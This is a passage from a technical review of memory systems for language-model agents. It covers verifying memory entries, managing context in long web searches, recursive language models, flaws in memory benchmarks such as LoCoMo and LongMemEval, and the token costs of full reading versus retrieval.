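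Rusu and colleagues also found that raw text gave more correct answers than their graph, 53.6% compared with 45.4%. The difference was largest for questions about what the assistant had said earlier, where raw text gave 91.1% and the graph 60.7%. Breaking a restaurant recommendation into separate items can preserve every restaurant but lose which one the assistant recommended.

Their extractor was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and better extraction can reverse the result. On EpBench, for example, the Generative Semantic Workspace's GPT-4o summaries beat a search of the original chapters. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) found that extracted facts are easier to locate but lose detail. One compromise is to search the short entries and then give the model the original text they came from. TSIM does something similar by returning whole episodes.

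### Linking entries to their sources

A memory system needs a link from each entry to the messages it came from so that it can return to the original text. The link should also record who made the statement. Ding and Wu examined every wrong answer about the source of a fact. The retrieved memory lacked the necessary information in 20 of 27 cases for Mem0, compared with 2 of 8 for A-MEM. A better answering model can't recover information missing from the retrieved memory.

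The links a model writes from memory entries to their source messages are often incomplete. Liu and Zhao first judged each entry using only the messages it cited, then added up to 12 earlier messages found by a word search. Nearly 60% of the entries that had looked unsupported turned out to be valid, because their links had left out messages that supported them.

This affects any check that reads only the cited messages. With Gemma 4 31B as the checker, the system kept 58.0% of these valid entries when it used citations alone and 95.5% when it also saw the additional messages. The gains were smaller for the other two models, from 82.1% to 93.8% and from 85.7% to 98.2%. Searching beyond the links therefore has a measured benefit for keeping true entries, but not for rejecting false ones.

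### Checking entries before storing them

Zhang and Li's ConsistencyGate has a model rate five times, from 0 to 1, how well the context supports a proposed entry. The system stores the entry only if the average is at least 0.7. They tested it on pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail, such as whether Caroline had moved from Sweden or Germany. The false entries stored are calculated from the published rates:

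| Conversations | True entries stored | False entries stored | False share of stored entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

Without the check, half the entries would have been false. On simpler, synthetic texts, the share of false entries fell to 1.2% with no loss of true entries, but Zhang and Li regard that as an upper limit on the method's performance.

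Liu and Zhao found that roughly 20% of entries were unsupported in practice, which is far less than half. If 20 of 100 proposed entries were false and the LoCoMo rates still applied, the check would block 14 false entries and 34 true ones. With the Multi-Session Chat rates, it would block about 9 false entries and 6 true ones. Whether the check is worth using depends on how harmful a false memory is compared with a missing one.

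The test was also easier than ordinary use, because Zhang and Li had put the correct facts in memory beforehand. Real errors are often additions that contradict nothing, like the invented reason for Ana's move. Checkers did much worse on the unsupported entries in Liu and Zhao's sample, accepting 59% to 89% of them, depending on the model and method. Two of the three models accepted more of these entries when shown more of the conversation. Several true facts can make a false connection between them look well supported.

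MOSAIC instead compares each new entry with similar ones already in memory and asks a model whether they conflict. It can then update the old entry, reject the new one or flag both for a person to review. Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure. MOSAIC detected 33, while six other memory systems detected between one and seven. The other systems ran on a different model, GPT-4o, and the results don't include how often MOSAIC raised false alarms. A conflict check also depends on what is already in memory, so if a false entry is stored first, a true one that arrives later may be mistaken for the error.

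Other designs try to build the check into training or to avoid discarding a whole entry when only part of it is wrong. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) scores each change to the memory on whether it covers the important new information, preserves valid old entries and adds only supported content, then uses the score as a training reward. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) splits a doubtful entry into atomic claims and corrects or discards only those that fail the check. If the entry is "Ana moved to Porto because of her new job" and only the reason is invented, the method could remove the reason and keep the move and the job. But it compares all the claims with a single message, so if Ana had mentioned the move and the job in separate messages, it could discard one of those true claims as well.

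## Memory in long searches and multi-step tasks

Suppose an agent has to fix a crash in a large program without changing how other programs call it. After three hours, it has tried two fixes that failed, found that only files over 2 GB cause the crash, and begun to suspect a second module. To carry on, it needs the goal and its restriction, the failed fixes and why they failed, the finding about file size, and the open question about the second module. Most other text that has passed through its context window, such as program output, is no longer useful.

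An agent that forgets the first fix may try it again. An agent may also remember the finding about file size but draw the wrong conclusion from it, which a better record won't prevent.

### Remembering a result and reasoning with it

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, tested these abilities separately in simulated worlds where a program knows the right answers. The worlds were grids of rooms with hazards such as fire and floods, chess games, and records of an agent working in a Linux terminal. Memory questions asked about earlier observations, while causal questions asked why something happened or what an action would lead to. Another set of terminal questions tested whether models would admit that the record didn't contain the answer. These are the error rates for models that reasoned before answering:

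| Model | Grid, memory | Grid, causal | Chess, memory | Chess, causal | Terminal, memory | Terminal, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 23.1% |
| o3 | 5.5% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 25.2% | 2.1% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2% | 24.0% | 8.3% | 44.0% | 11.1% | 36.5% |

In the grids, all four models were far better at recalling what they had seen than at working out its consequences. Opus 4.6 made almost no mistakes about earlier captures in a chess game but was wrong about nearly half of the hypothetical moves.

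The remaining memory errors often involve something that has changed. In one grid where objects drift down a river, models tended to repeat positions from an outdated notice board instead of working out how far the objects had moved. In the terminal, 187 of the 529 questions test whether a model gives an old value when the record contains a newer one. These records are at most 60,000 characters long, well within any current context window.

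Some apparent memory failures are failures to calculate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 85.4% of the chess memory questions wrong, compared with none when it reasoned first. But reasoning raised Opus 4.6's error rate on causal questions in the grids from 20.1% to 25.2%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

### Search agents that stop too early

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail as their searches grow longer. They used four open-weight models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. They excluded closed models such as GPT-5.4 because they needed to read the models' reasoning, which developers of closed models usually encrypt.

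The questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch require searching the web, while BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents. The agents could search and open pages for up to 100 turns, and Xia and colleagues generally ran each experiment five times.

A language model then sorted the endings into four types, and agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 cases. An agent could give up, answer confidently, give a clear answer while its reasoning admitted doubt, or reach a limit without answering. The table shows the results for 100 BrowseComp questions:

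| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 36.0% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33.8% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |

In these runs, the models stopped without an answer or gave a doubtful one long before the context window was full, and did so more often as the search grew longer. No run ended because the agent ran out of space or turns.

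An uncertain answer can mislead a user who doesn't see the reasoning. In one case, an agent had to name the 2005 governor of a state with the lowest population density in its country, a long border with a neighbouring state and a state bird that another state shares. The agent answered Frank Murkowski of Alaska, although it had noted that Alaska borders no other US state and doesn't share its bird. The right answer was a governor in India.

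Question difficulty explains only part of the problem. These two endings were also common when a model failed a question that it got right in at least four of five attempts, which suggests that it often stopped too soon.

The study also measured how many steps in each search showed repeated failure or no progress. Among searches of similar length, those with more of these steps were more likely to end with the model giving up or giving a doubtful wrong answer. This resembles self-conditioning, in which a record of failure makes further failure more likely. But harder questions also produce more failed steps, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

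Telling the agent to keep searching, up to twice, barely helped. The combined rate of the two endings on BrowseComp fell from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 and from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5.

The problem may be much smaller in the best current models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra answers 91.5% of BrowseComp's questions correctly, so all kinds of failure together affect at most 8.5% of the questions.

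### Seven ways to manage a search agent's context

Xia and colleagues then tested seven methods of reducing what stays in the window. They fall into three categories:

- **Compaction:** the agent replaces its history with a summary. In one version it does so when the history reaches a set length, in another every ten turns, and in the third when at least half of the last ten turns show no progress.
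- **Trimming:** the software deletes search results and page text but keeps the agent's reasoning. One version deletes everything except the last result when the history reaches a set length. Another always keeps the last three turns in full and deletes older results. The third does the same and adds a summary when the history grows too long.
- **Isolation:** the main agent gives parts of the task to sub-agents, which have their own context and return only a summary.

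The first four columns of figures are for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, and the last two are average accuracy across all three benchmarks:

| Method | Correct | Gave up, or uncertain and wrong | No answer | Tool calls | Average, Qwen3.5 | Average, GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| Summary at a set length | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 | 59.3% | 60.4% |
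| Summary every ten turns | 46.6% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 53.7 | 60.7% | 58.2% |
| Summary when stuck | 45.8% | 4.6% | 37.0% | 53.4 | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Delete all but the last result | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Keep the last three turns | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Keep the last three turns, with a summary | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 | 64.9% | 57.5% |

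Every method raised average accuracy and made the agent search more. Xia and colleagues conclude that these methods work mainly by leading the agent to keep searching, because a shorter history contains fewer traces of failure.

The figures support this, but further searching often ended without an answer. Summarising at a set length cut the share of Qwen3.5 runs that gave up or ended in doubt by 51 percentage points. The share of correct answers rose by only 11.6 points, while the share of runs without an answer rose by 38. Summarising earlier, at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, added 16 tool calls per question but raised accuracy by less than two points.

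Xia and colleagues advise using sub-agents with models that are good at agent tasks and trimming with weaker ones. Sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5 on average, and they raised GLM-5.0's score on BrowseComp from 44.6% without context management to 60.0%. But without context management, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 differ by less than three points on average, which is little reason to call one strong and the other weak. Developers would do better to test both methods on the model they plan to use.

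#### Filtering parallel attempts

An agent can also start again. Xia and colleagues ran eight separate attempts at each question without managing the context. They removed attempts that had given up or ended in doubt, unless that would leave none, then chose an answer by majority vote or took it from the shortest attempt or the one with the fewest turns.

Filtering raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the method of choosing an answer. With majority voting, for example, Qwen3.5 rose from 64.9% to 69.4%. The filter works because answers the model states confidently are more likely to be right. On BrowseComp, about 78% of Qwen3.5's confident answers were right, compared with 35% of all its attempts. The filter can't remove confident mistakes, and it requires access to the model's reasoning.

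### What each mechanism keeps and loses

The mechanisms differ in what the model can still see after earlier text leaves its window:

| Mechanism | What the model sees next | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of its work so far | Details that the summary leaves out |
| Deleting old tool output | Its own reasoning and the latest results | Facts that its reasoning never mentioned |
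| Fixed-size memory | A short memory and the next piece of text | Anything that one rewrite drops |
| Append-only notes | All its notes and the current page | Anything it never wrote down |
| Calling itself on parts of the input | Its own code and short extracts of the output | Connections between parts that it never examines together |

#### Compaction and deletion

Repeated compaction loses facts because each summary is made from the previous one. If each summary keeps 90% of the facts in the one before it, 59% remain after five summaries and 35% after ten. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) measured this with twelve facts spread through a long document. A model that repeatedly summarised what it had read recalled between 33% and 56% of them, and did worst when it summarised most often. A model that could search an archive of the original text recalled about 95%. The test favours the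 archive somewhat, because each fact was a value stored under a key, which is easy to search for.

Deletion leaves the agent's reasoning intact, and during a search the agent can often fetch a deleted page again. Keeping only the last three turns in full raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 65.6% to 80.2%, a larger gain than any of the other six methods produced. But the agent can still read its own account of every failed attempt. That may be why Qwen3.5 still gave up or ended in doubt in a third of its BrowseComp runs with this method, compared with 2% to 5% when it summarised.

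#### MemAgent: a memory rewritten after each segment

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read long documents through a window of about 8,000 tokens. At each step, the model reads the question, a memory of up to 1,024 tokens and the next 5,000 tokens of text, then writes a new memory that replaces the old one. After the last segment, it answers from the question and the memory alone. Each step takes about the same amount of computation, so the total computation grows in proportion to the document's length.

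Training used reinforcement learning with a reward for the right final answer, and every rewrite in a successful attempt shared the credit. The table shows accuracy on questions whose evidence lies among many distracting passages:

| Model | 7K tokens | 112K | 896K | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | 80.5% | 81.3% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| QwenLong-L1, 32 billion | 72.7% | 31.3% | 11.7% | not tested |
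| Qwen2.5-1M, 14 billion | 60.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

A document of 3.5 million tokens takes about 700 rewrites. If a fact had a 99.9% chance of surviving each one, a fact from the first segment would have only a 50% chance of reaching the end, so the trained model must preserve relevant facts more reliably than that. Yu and colleagues also tested documents of up to 448,000 tokens with one group of key facts at the start and the other at the end. Average accuracy didn't fall. Without the training, accuracy declined substantially as documents grew.

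The model has an important advantage here because it receives the question before the document and can discard anything irrelevant to it. Answering a different question would require reading the document again. The model's lead also nearly disappears on shorter documents dense with relevant information. On five sets of questions about such documents, it averaged 51.0%, compared with 50.7% for QwenLong-L1.

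#### Notes that the agent cannot overwrite

An agent on a website often can't tell which details it will need later. In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents whose memory was rewritten lost facts and error messages, then repeated their mistakes. AMBER's agent reads a page, chooses an action and writes a note, which the software adds to a list the agent can't edit. The page and the reasoning then leave the context window, but every note stays.

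On WebArena Lite, a set of tasks on realistic websites, permanent notes raised the average success rate by 4.09 percentage points over a rewritten memory. The rewritten memory caught up only after training on much more expensive examples. Savadikar and colleagues therefore think it did worse because rewriting is harder to learn, not because it holds too little information. A model must learn to copy each fact through every rewrite, and a single reward at the end gives it little guidance. But a list of permanent notes keeps growing, and false notes stay on it, so the agent has to notice any later correction.

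*Memex(RL)* (2026) trained an agent to store records under an index and look them up. Over the course of training, the agent's compressions of its history fell from 6.5 to about three per task, and its lookups rose from one to six or seven. Its success rate on simulated household tasks rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agent was also learning the tasks, so not all of that gain came from better use of memory.

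#### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system, called an RLM, that stores the input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting all of it in the model's context window. The software gives the model the input's length and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search or divide the text, and can send pieces to other language model calls. The session keeps their results as variables, and the main model sees only short extracts of what the code prints. For example, to sort 5,000 questions by topic and count each group, the code could send them out in batches, collect the labels and count them.

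Their main tests used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the extra calls. OOLONG requires labelling nearly every line of the input and combining the labels, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. The last column gives F1 scores and the others the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | Questions about code (23K–4.2M tokens) | Search in 1,000 documents (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
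|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without extra model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with extra model calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero only because the documents didn't fit in its window. Compaction was also at a disadvantage, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries to save money. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the RLM on the first two tasks once it could read the input from a file. For finding information, keeping the text outside the window seems to matter most. The extra calls help when the answer depends on nearly every line, but they raise the average cost per OOLONG question to $0.43, from $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

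The method depends on the model writing good code and dividing the task sensibly. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and its OOLONG score fell from 48.0% to 26.0% when its extra calls could start further calls.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the experiment with two other models and 20 questions per test. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone but 60.0% as an RLM. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it scored zero alone largely because of format. It had found answers but written long explanations instead of the short reply the test required.

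Both models found a simple needle every time on their own. DeepSeek's success rate fell to 85% when it ran as an RLM with one level of calls, and to 70% with two levels. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 seconds with two levels. Storing the evidence outside the model also doesn't prevent hallucination if the model never looks at it. In one run, the question asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text, and DeepSeek answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training.

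### Notes in current products

Developers now combine several of these ideas. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its coding agent, Codex, a way to keep notes when the context window fills. The notes carry over to the next window, so the model doesn't have to repeatedly compress everything into a single summary. OpenAI says that each compression can lose details such as why a fix failed, which the agent repairing the crash would need. The model can also search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes.

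The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. The design fits the evidence that a searchable archive preserves more than repeated summaries do. But OpenAI doesn't compare Astra's scores with and without the notes. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 37.3%, but this comparison between models doesn't measure what the notes add.

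Anthropic tested memory when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model played the deck-building game *Slay the Spire* with access to files that saved its notes. The notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the scores behind these ratios, so a threefold gain could mean 30 points against 10 or 3 against 1. The comparison also can't separate writing better notes from using them better. Notes work well in a game with fixed rules because a lesson from one fight often applies to the next, whereas a research report may need each fact only once. Neither company measured whether the notes contained false statements, or whether they reduced false statements in the finished work.

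### Better reasoning or a longer attempt

A fair test of memory gives an agent without it the same amount of searching. Xia and colleagues compared managed searches with several filtered attempts by an ordinary agent, using a similar total number of tool calls. The best managed search still did better on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, so extra searching doesn't fully explain its advantage. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, the separate attempts did as well or better.

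Stored results can also help when the input is short. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 difficult problems made of smaller ones that depend on each other. As an RLM, the model could save each partial result and pass it to the next step. These are the percentages it solved:

| Method | All | Chess | Logic | Chemistry | Computer science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 36.6 | 53.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 26.0 |
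| RLM | 50.6 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| RLM with hints on dividing the problem | 65.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Without hints, the same tools that nearly solved the chess problems made the model much worse at mathematics and computer science. The hints reversed both losses, so the model probably had trouble deciding how to divide the work rather than storing the results. Some of the gain may come from running code, which GPT-5.2 alone could not do.

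Memory therefore improves reasoning when a later step needs an exact earlier result and the model can use it. In AMBER, for example, an agent that recalls an error message can choose a different action. When an agent already has what it needs but has stopped trying, clearing its history mostly gives it another attempt. That can be worthwhile, but many of those attempts don't finish. When Qwen3.5 used sub-agents, its best method on BrowseComp, 30.4% of runs reached a limit without an answer. It is unclear whether more turns would have produced right answers or confident wrong ones.

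## Long context, retrieval and memory compared on the same tasks

A system can answer questions about a long archive by having the model read all of it, by searching it for relevant passages, or by turning it into memory entries beforehand. A fair comparison uses the same model, material and questions for every method. It also either holds resources equal across methods or reports how much each one uses, including the resources needed to build a memory.

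### How the setup can decide the result

Published scores for Mem0 on LoCoMo's long conversations vary widely. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) measured 57.7% for a version built on small models. Zep, a competitor, puts the best score in Mem0's own earlier results at about 68%. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents another competing system, lists Mem0 at 92.5%. Whether a new system that scored 80% would appear better than Mem0 therefore depends on which of these scores is used as the baseline.

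A comparison can also mislead if it leaves out the simplest baseline, a model that reads the full text. This baseline is necessary whenever the text fits in the context window. Zep points out that in Mem0's own results, a model that read the entire conversation scored about 73%, five points more than the memory system. On EpBench's short book, the Generative Semantic Workspace did no better than GPT-4o reading everything. The full-context scores also have to be credible. EM-LLM's lead over full context came from four tasks where the full-context scores were suspiciously low.

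Evaluations of elaborate retrieval systems should include a simple search as a baseline. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) compared two multistage systems with simpler retrieval and with reading the whole document. According to the summary by Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a well-tuned single search can match the multistage systems when both get the same number of tokens.

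### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten invented conversations, each spread over many sessions. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit counted about 16,000 tokens per conversation, while *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) gives an average of 26,000. Either way, a conversation takes up less than 3% of a million-token window. Some questions need one fact, and others need several facts, a date or outside knowledge. The remaining 446 questions, called "adversarial", have no answer in the conversation.

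*ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of the adversarial questions have no reference answer. Some researchers therefore exclude these questions, while others give a point whenever the response contains "no information available". *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) warns that this scoring rule rewards a system for removing content.

The remaining questions have faults too. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 errors in the 1,540 reference answers, and *Mnemosyne* (2025) also reports inaccurate ones. A system that was always right would therefore score about 93.6% under strict marking. Agent Zero Memory reports 93.6%, and its two closest competitors report 92.5% and 92.2%, so the differences between them may not reflect better memory. The usual model judge is also lenient, and accepted up to 63% of the answers that penfieldlabs had deliberately made wrong.

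LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 40 chat sessions. The questions cover what the user said, what the assistant said, what the user prefers, when something happened, which facts have changed, and what several sessions show together. In the standard version, the histories are 95,000 to 104,000 tokens long. penfieldlabs objects that because each history fits in a modern context window, the benchmark tests long context more than memory.

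*Convomem Benchmark* (2025) criticises LongMemEval for taking its filler conversations from other datasets, which could make the relevant sessions easier to spot. LongMemEval also has only 30 questions about preferences, so one answer changes the preference score by more than three points. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) adds that both tests mix memory with reasoning.

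Scores on LongMemEval are also close to the ceiling. Agent Zero Memory reports 95.6%, about four questions more than the next system's 94.9%. Its score stayed within 3.4 points across eight models, which its developers take as proof that the memory design determines quality. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses that conclude instead that scores increasingly reflect the model as context windows grow. Agent Zero Memory's eight scores were all above 92%, which left little room for good models to differ. But the choice of model mattered a great deal when models read the full histories themselves. In tests by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, GPT-5-mini scored 82.4% and GPT-OSS-120B 48.2%.

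### Four methods on the same conversations

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) compared four main methods on LoCoMo. One method gave the model the whole conversation. Ordinary retrieval gave it the ten messages most similar to the question. A-Mem, an agentic memory, used a language model to annotate every message with keywords and tags and link it to related messages, then retrieved ten of these annotated messages.

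The fourth method added to ordinary retrieval an episodic memory that stored the model's own attempts at answering rather than events in the conversation. The model first answered 199 questions about one conversation, saw the correct answers, and wrote a short reflection on each attempt. It might write, for example, that it should work out dates from when a message was sent. For each new question about the other nine conversations, the model received the three most similar attempts with their reflections.

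The scores for answerable questions measure word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. They are unweighted averages of the four published question types. For unanswerable questions, the score is the percentage of responses that contained "no information available":

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, answerable | Llama, unanswerable | Qwen2.5 7B, answerable | Qwen, unanswerable | GPT-4o mini, answerable | GPT-4o mini, unanswerable | Tokens per question, GPT-4o mini |
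|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 27.9 | 25.9 | 6.4 | 77.5 | 29.9 | 52.9 | 23,132 |
| Retrieval | 6.3 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 95.3 | 30.7 | 84.3 | 649 |
| A-Mem | 2.6 | 65.3 | 12.1 | 81.1 | 23.9 | 64.9 | 3,514 |
| Retrieval with reflections | 11.6 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 95.6 | 34.3 | 77.6 | 969 |

Retrieval with reflections used 96% fewer tokens than reading the whole conversation and gave GPT-4o mini its best score on answerable questions. A-Mem used 85% fewer, not counting the two model calls it needs to store each message. Terranova and colleagues conclude that memory can cut token use by more than 90% while keeping accuracy competitive. Their conclusion holds for GPT-4o mini and Qwen, but Llama's score on answerable questions fell by more than half with every alternative to reading the whole conversation.

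They also conclude that stronger models can use more complex memory. Models without instruction training did poorly with A-Mem, partly because it requires output in a fixed format. The pattern is less clear among the instruction-trained models in the table. GPT-4o mini did best with reflections, Qwen did equally well with plain retrieval and A-Mem, and Llama did best with no memory at all.

One result strongly supports the claim that episodic memory helps models recognise what they don't know. Reflections raised Llama's score on unanswerable questions from 14.3 to 71.8. Llama also answered more of the other questions correctly than it did with plain retrieval, so it was not simply declining more often. Reflections changed almost nothing for Qwen, and GPT-4o mini's score on unanswerable questions fell from 84.3 to 77.6. With A-Mem, Llama reached 65.3 on unanswerable questions but got almost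 nothing else right.

The results by question type are less certain because the type labels may be in the wrong order. Terranova and colleagues list questions that need outside knowledge among the hardest, but GPT-4o mini scores higher on them than on the other three answerable types with every method.

### One source, several sources and summaries

Banerjee and colleagues compared retrieval with full reading on two sets of questions. Each question in the first set is about a single scientific paper, identified by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Both methods worked from the same 11 papers, but the retriever gave the model only three paragraphs. Questions in the second set need facts from two to four news articles, and the retriever gave the model ten passages. The models had to cite the lines that supported their answers.

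| Model | One paper, full text | One paper, retrieval | Several articles, full text | Several articles, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.5% | 55.3% | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2% | 51.3% | 82% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8% | 53.9% | 78% | 44% |

The gap is much larger for questions about several articles, but that comparison favours full reading. The model with the full text received every article that contained evidence plus 20 others, while the retriever had to search all 609 articles. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and present the gap as an effect of searching a large collection, not as a pure difference between the methods. The samples are also small, with 38 answerable questions about papers and 50 about news. On the paper questions, GPT-5's lead with the full text is about two questions.

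Much of the retriever's difficulty came from missing some of the necessary facts. Ten passages included at least one necessary fact for 82% of the news questions, but every necessary fact for only 19%. GPT-5 still answered 60% correctly, so it must often have guessed, used its parametric memory or found the same facts in other passages. Retrieving 200 passages provided about as much text as full reading, but all three models still scored lower when they had to cite evidence.

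Retrieval also works less well when a question shares no words with its evidence. In another of their tests, the text said that Stuart was vegan and the question asked who could not eat Brandade, a fish dish. To be sure of including the evidence, the retriever had to return about 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000 and 202,000 from a text of a million, or about a fifth of the text in both cases. Retrieval still reduced the amount of text to read, but by far less than it does for a direct question.

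Summarising requires material from many parts of a text. Terranova and colleagues tested it on QMSum, in which a model summarises what a meeting covered on a given subject. GPT-4o mini scored 27.7 with the whole meeting, 20.0 with retrieval and 24.2 with retrieval and reflections. For Llama, adding reflections to retrieval raised the score from 8.9 to 18.9, compared with 10.7 for the full text. Some of that gain probably comes from format, because the original instructions asked for short answers and the reference summaries are long. These scores again measure word overlap rather than accuracy.

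### What a memory of extracted facts loses

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested a memory of extracted facts against full reading. GPT-5-nano extracted facts from each conversation, and GPT-5-mini answered from the 20 most relevant. In the other condition, GPT-5-mini read the whole conversation:

| Test | Extracted facts | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% |
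| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% |

The extraction reduced each LongMemEval history from about 101,600 tokens to 2,900. One user went to yoga twice a week and later three times, but the memory returned only the old number. Another user asked how many days had passed between two museum visits, and the memory had stored an interest in art but neither date. The gap was smaller on PersonaMem v2, whose questions cover stable facts and preferences that fit easily into short entries.

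This memory system is weak because it used a small model to extract facts and didn't keep the original text. The result shows that extraction with a small model loses a lot of information, but a better memory could close much of the gap.

### Checking a long summary in pieces

*LongNovel* (2026) compares full reading with retrieval on a different task, deciding whether a summary of a novel contains a hallucination. Its main measure averages a model's accuracy on summaries with hallucinations and its accuracy on summaries without them, so guessing scores 0.5.

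The retrieval method cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters and matched each piece with a passage from the novel. If the model rejected a piece, it checked that piece again against the full text. The whole summary failed if this second check confirmed even one rejection.

| Model and method | 64,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full text | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-V3, retrieval | 0.510 | 0.500 |
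| GPT-5.2, full text | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 0.830 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, full text | 0.830 | 0.830 |

DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval at 64,000 tokens scores 0.510 in the results table but 0.530 in the discussion. Both scores are close to what guessing would produce. GPT-5.2's gains of one and two points could be due to chance, because each point represents only one of the 100 summaries at each length.

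*LongNovel* attributes DeepSeek-V3's collapse to accumulating errors. If a summary has 50 pieces and the model wrongly rejects 2% of accurate pieces even after the second check, only 36% of fully accurate summaries would pass. At a rate of 0.5%, 78% would pass, so a more reliable judge can still perform well under the same procedure. DeepSeek-V3 also did better with longer pieces, as this explanation predicts.

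The result is more a warning about combining many small judgments than about retrieval. The method barely narrowed the text, since the model still read nearly 60% of the novel for each check, on average. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with its successor helped far more than adding retrieval to either model.

### What each method costs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for the model of that name. At that price, reading an entire 500,000-token archive would cost $5 per question, while reading 5,000 retrieved tokens would cost $0.05.

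Prompt caching narrows the gap by storing the processed text so that later questions can reuse it at a lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 for cached ones. OpenAI charges $10 and $1 for GPT-6 Astra, but doubles both rates when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. For the same archive, the input costs are:

| Model | Full reading, no cache | First reading, stored in cache | Each later reading from cache | 5,000 retrieved tokens |
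|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5.00 | $6.25 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.10 | $0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $0.05 |

The cost of filling Fable 5.2's cache assumes the 25% surcharge in Anthropic's *Pricing*, which predates the model's release. Twenty questions in quick succession would cost $0.80 with retrieval, $6.90 with the archive cached, and $80 if the model read the full archive each time without a cache.

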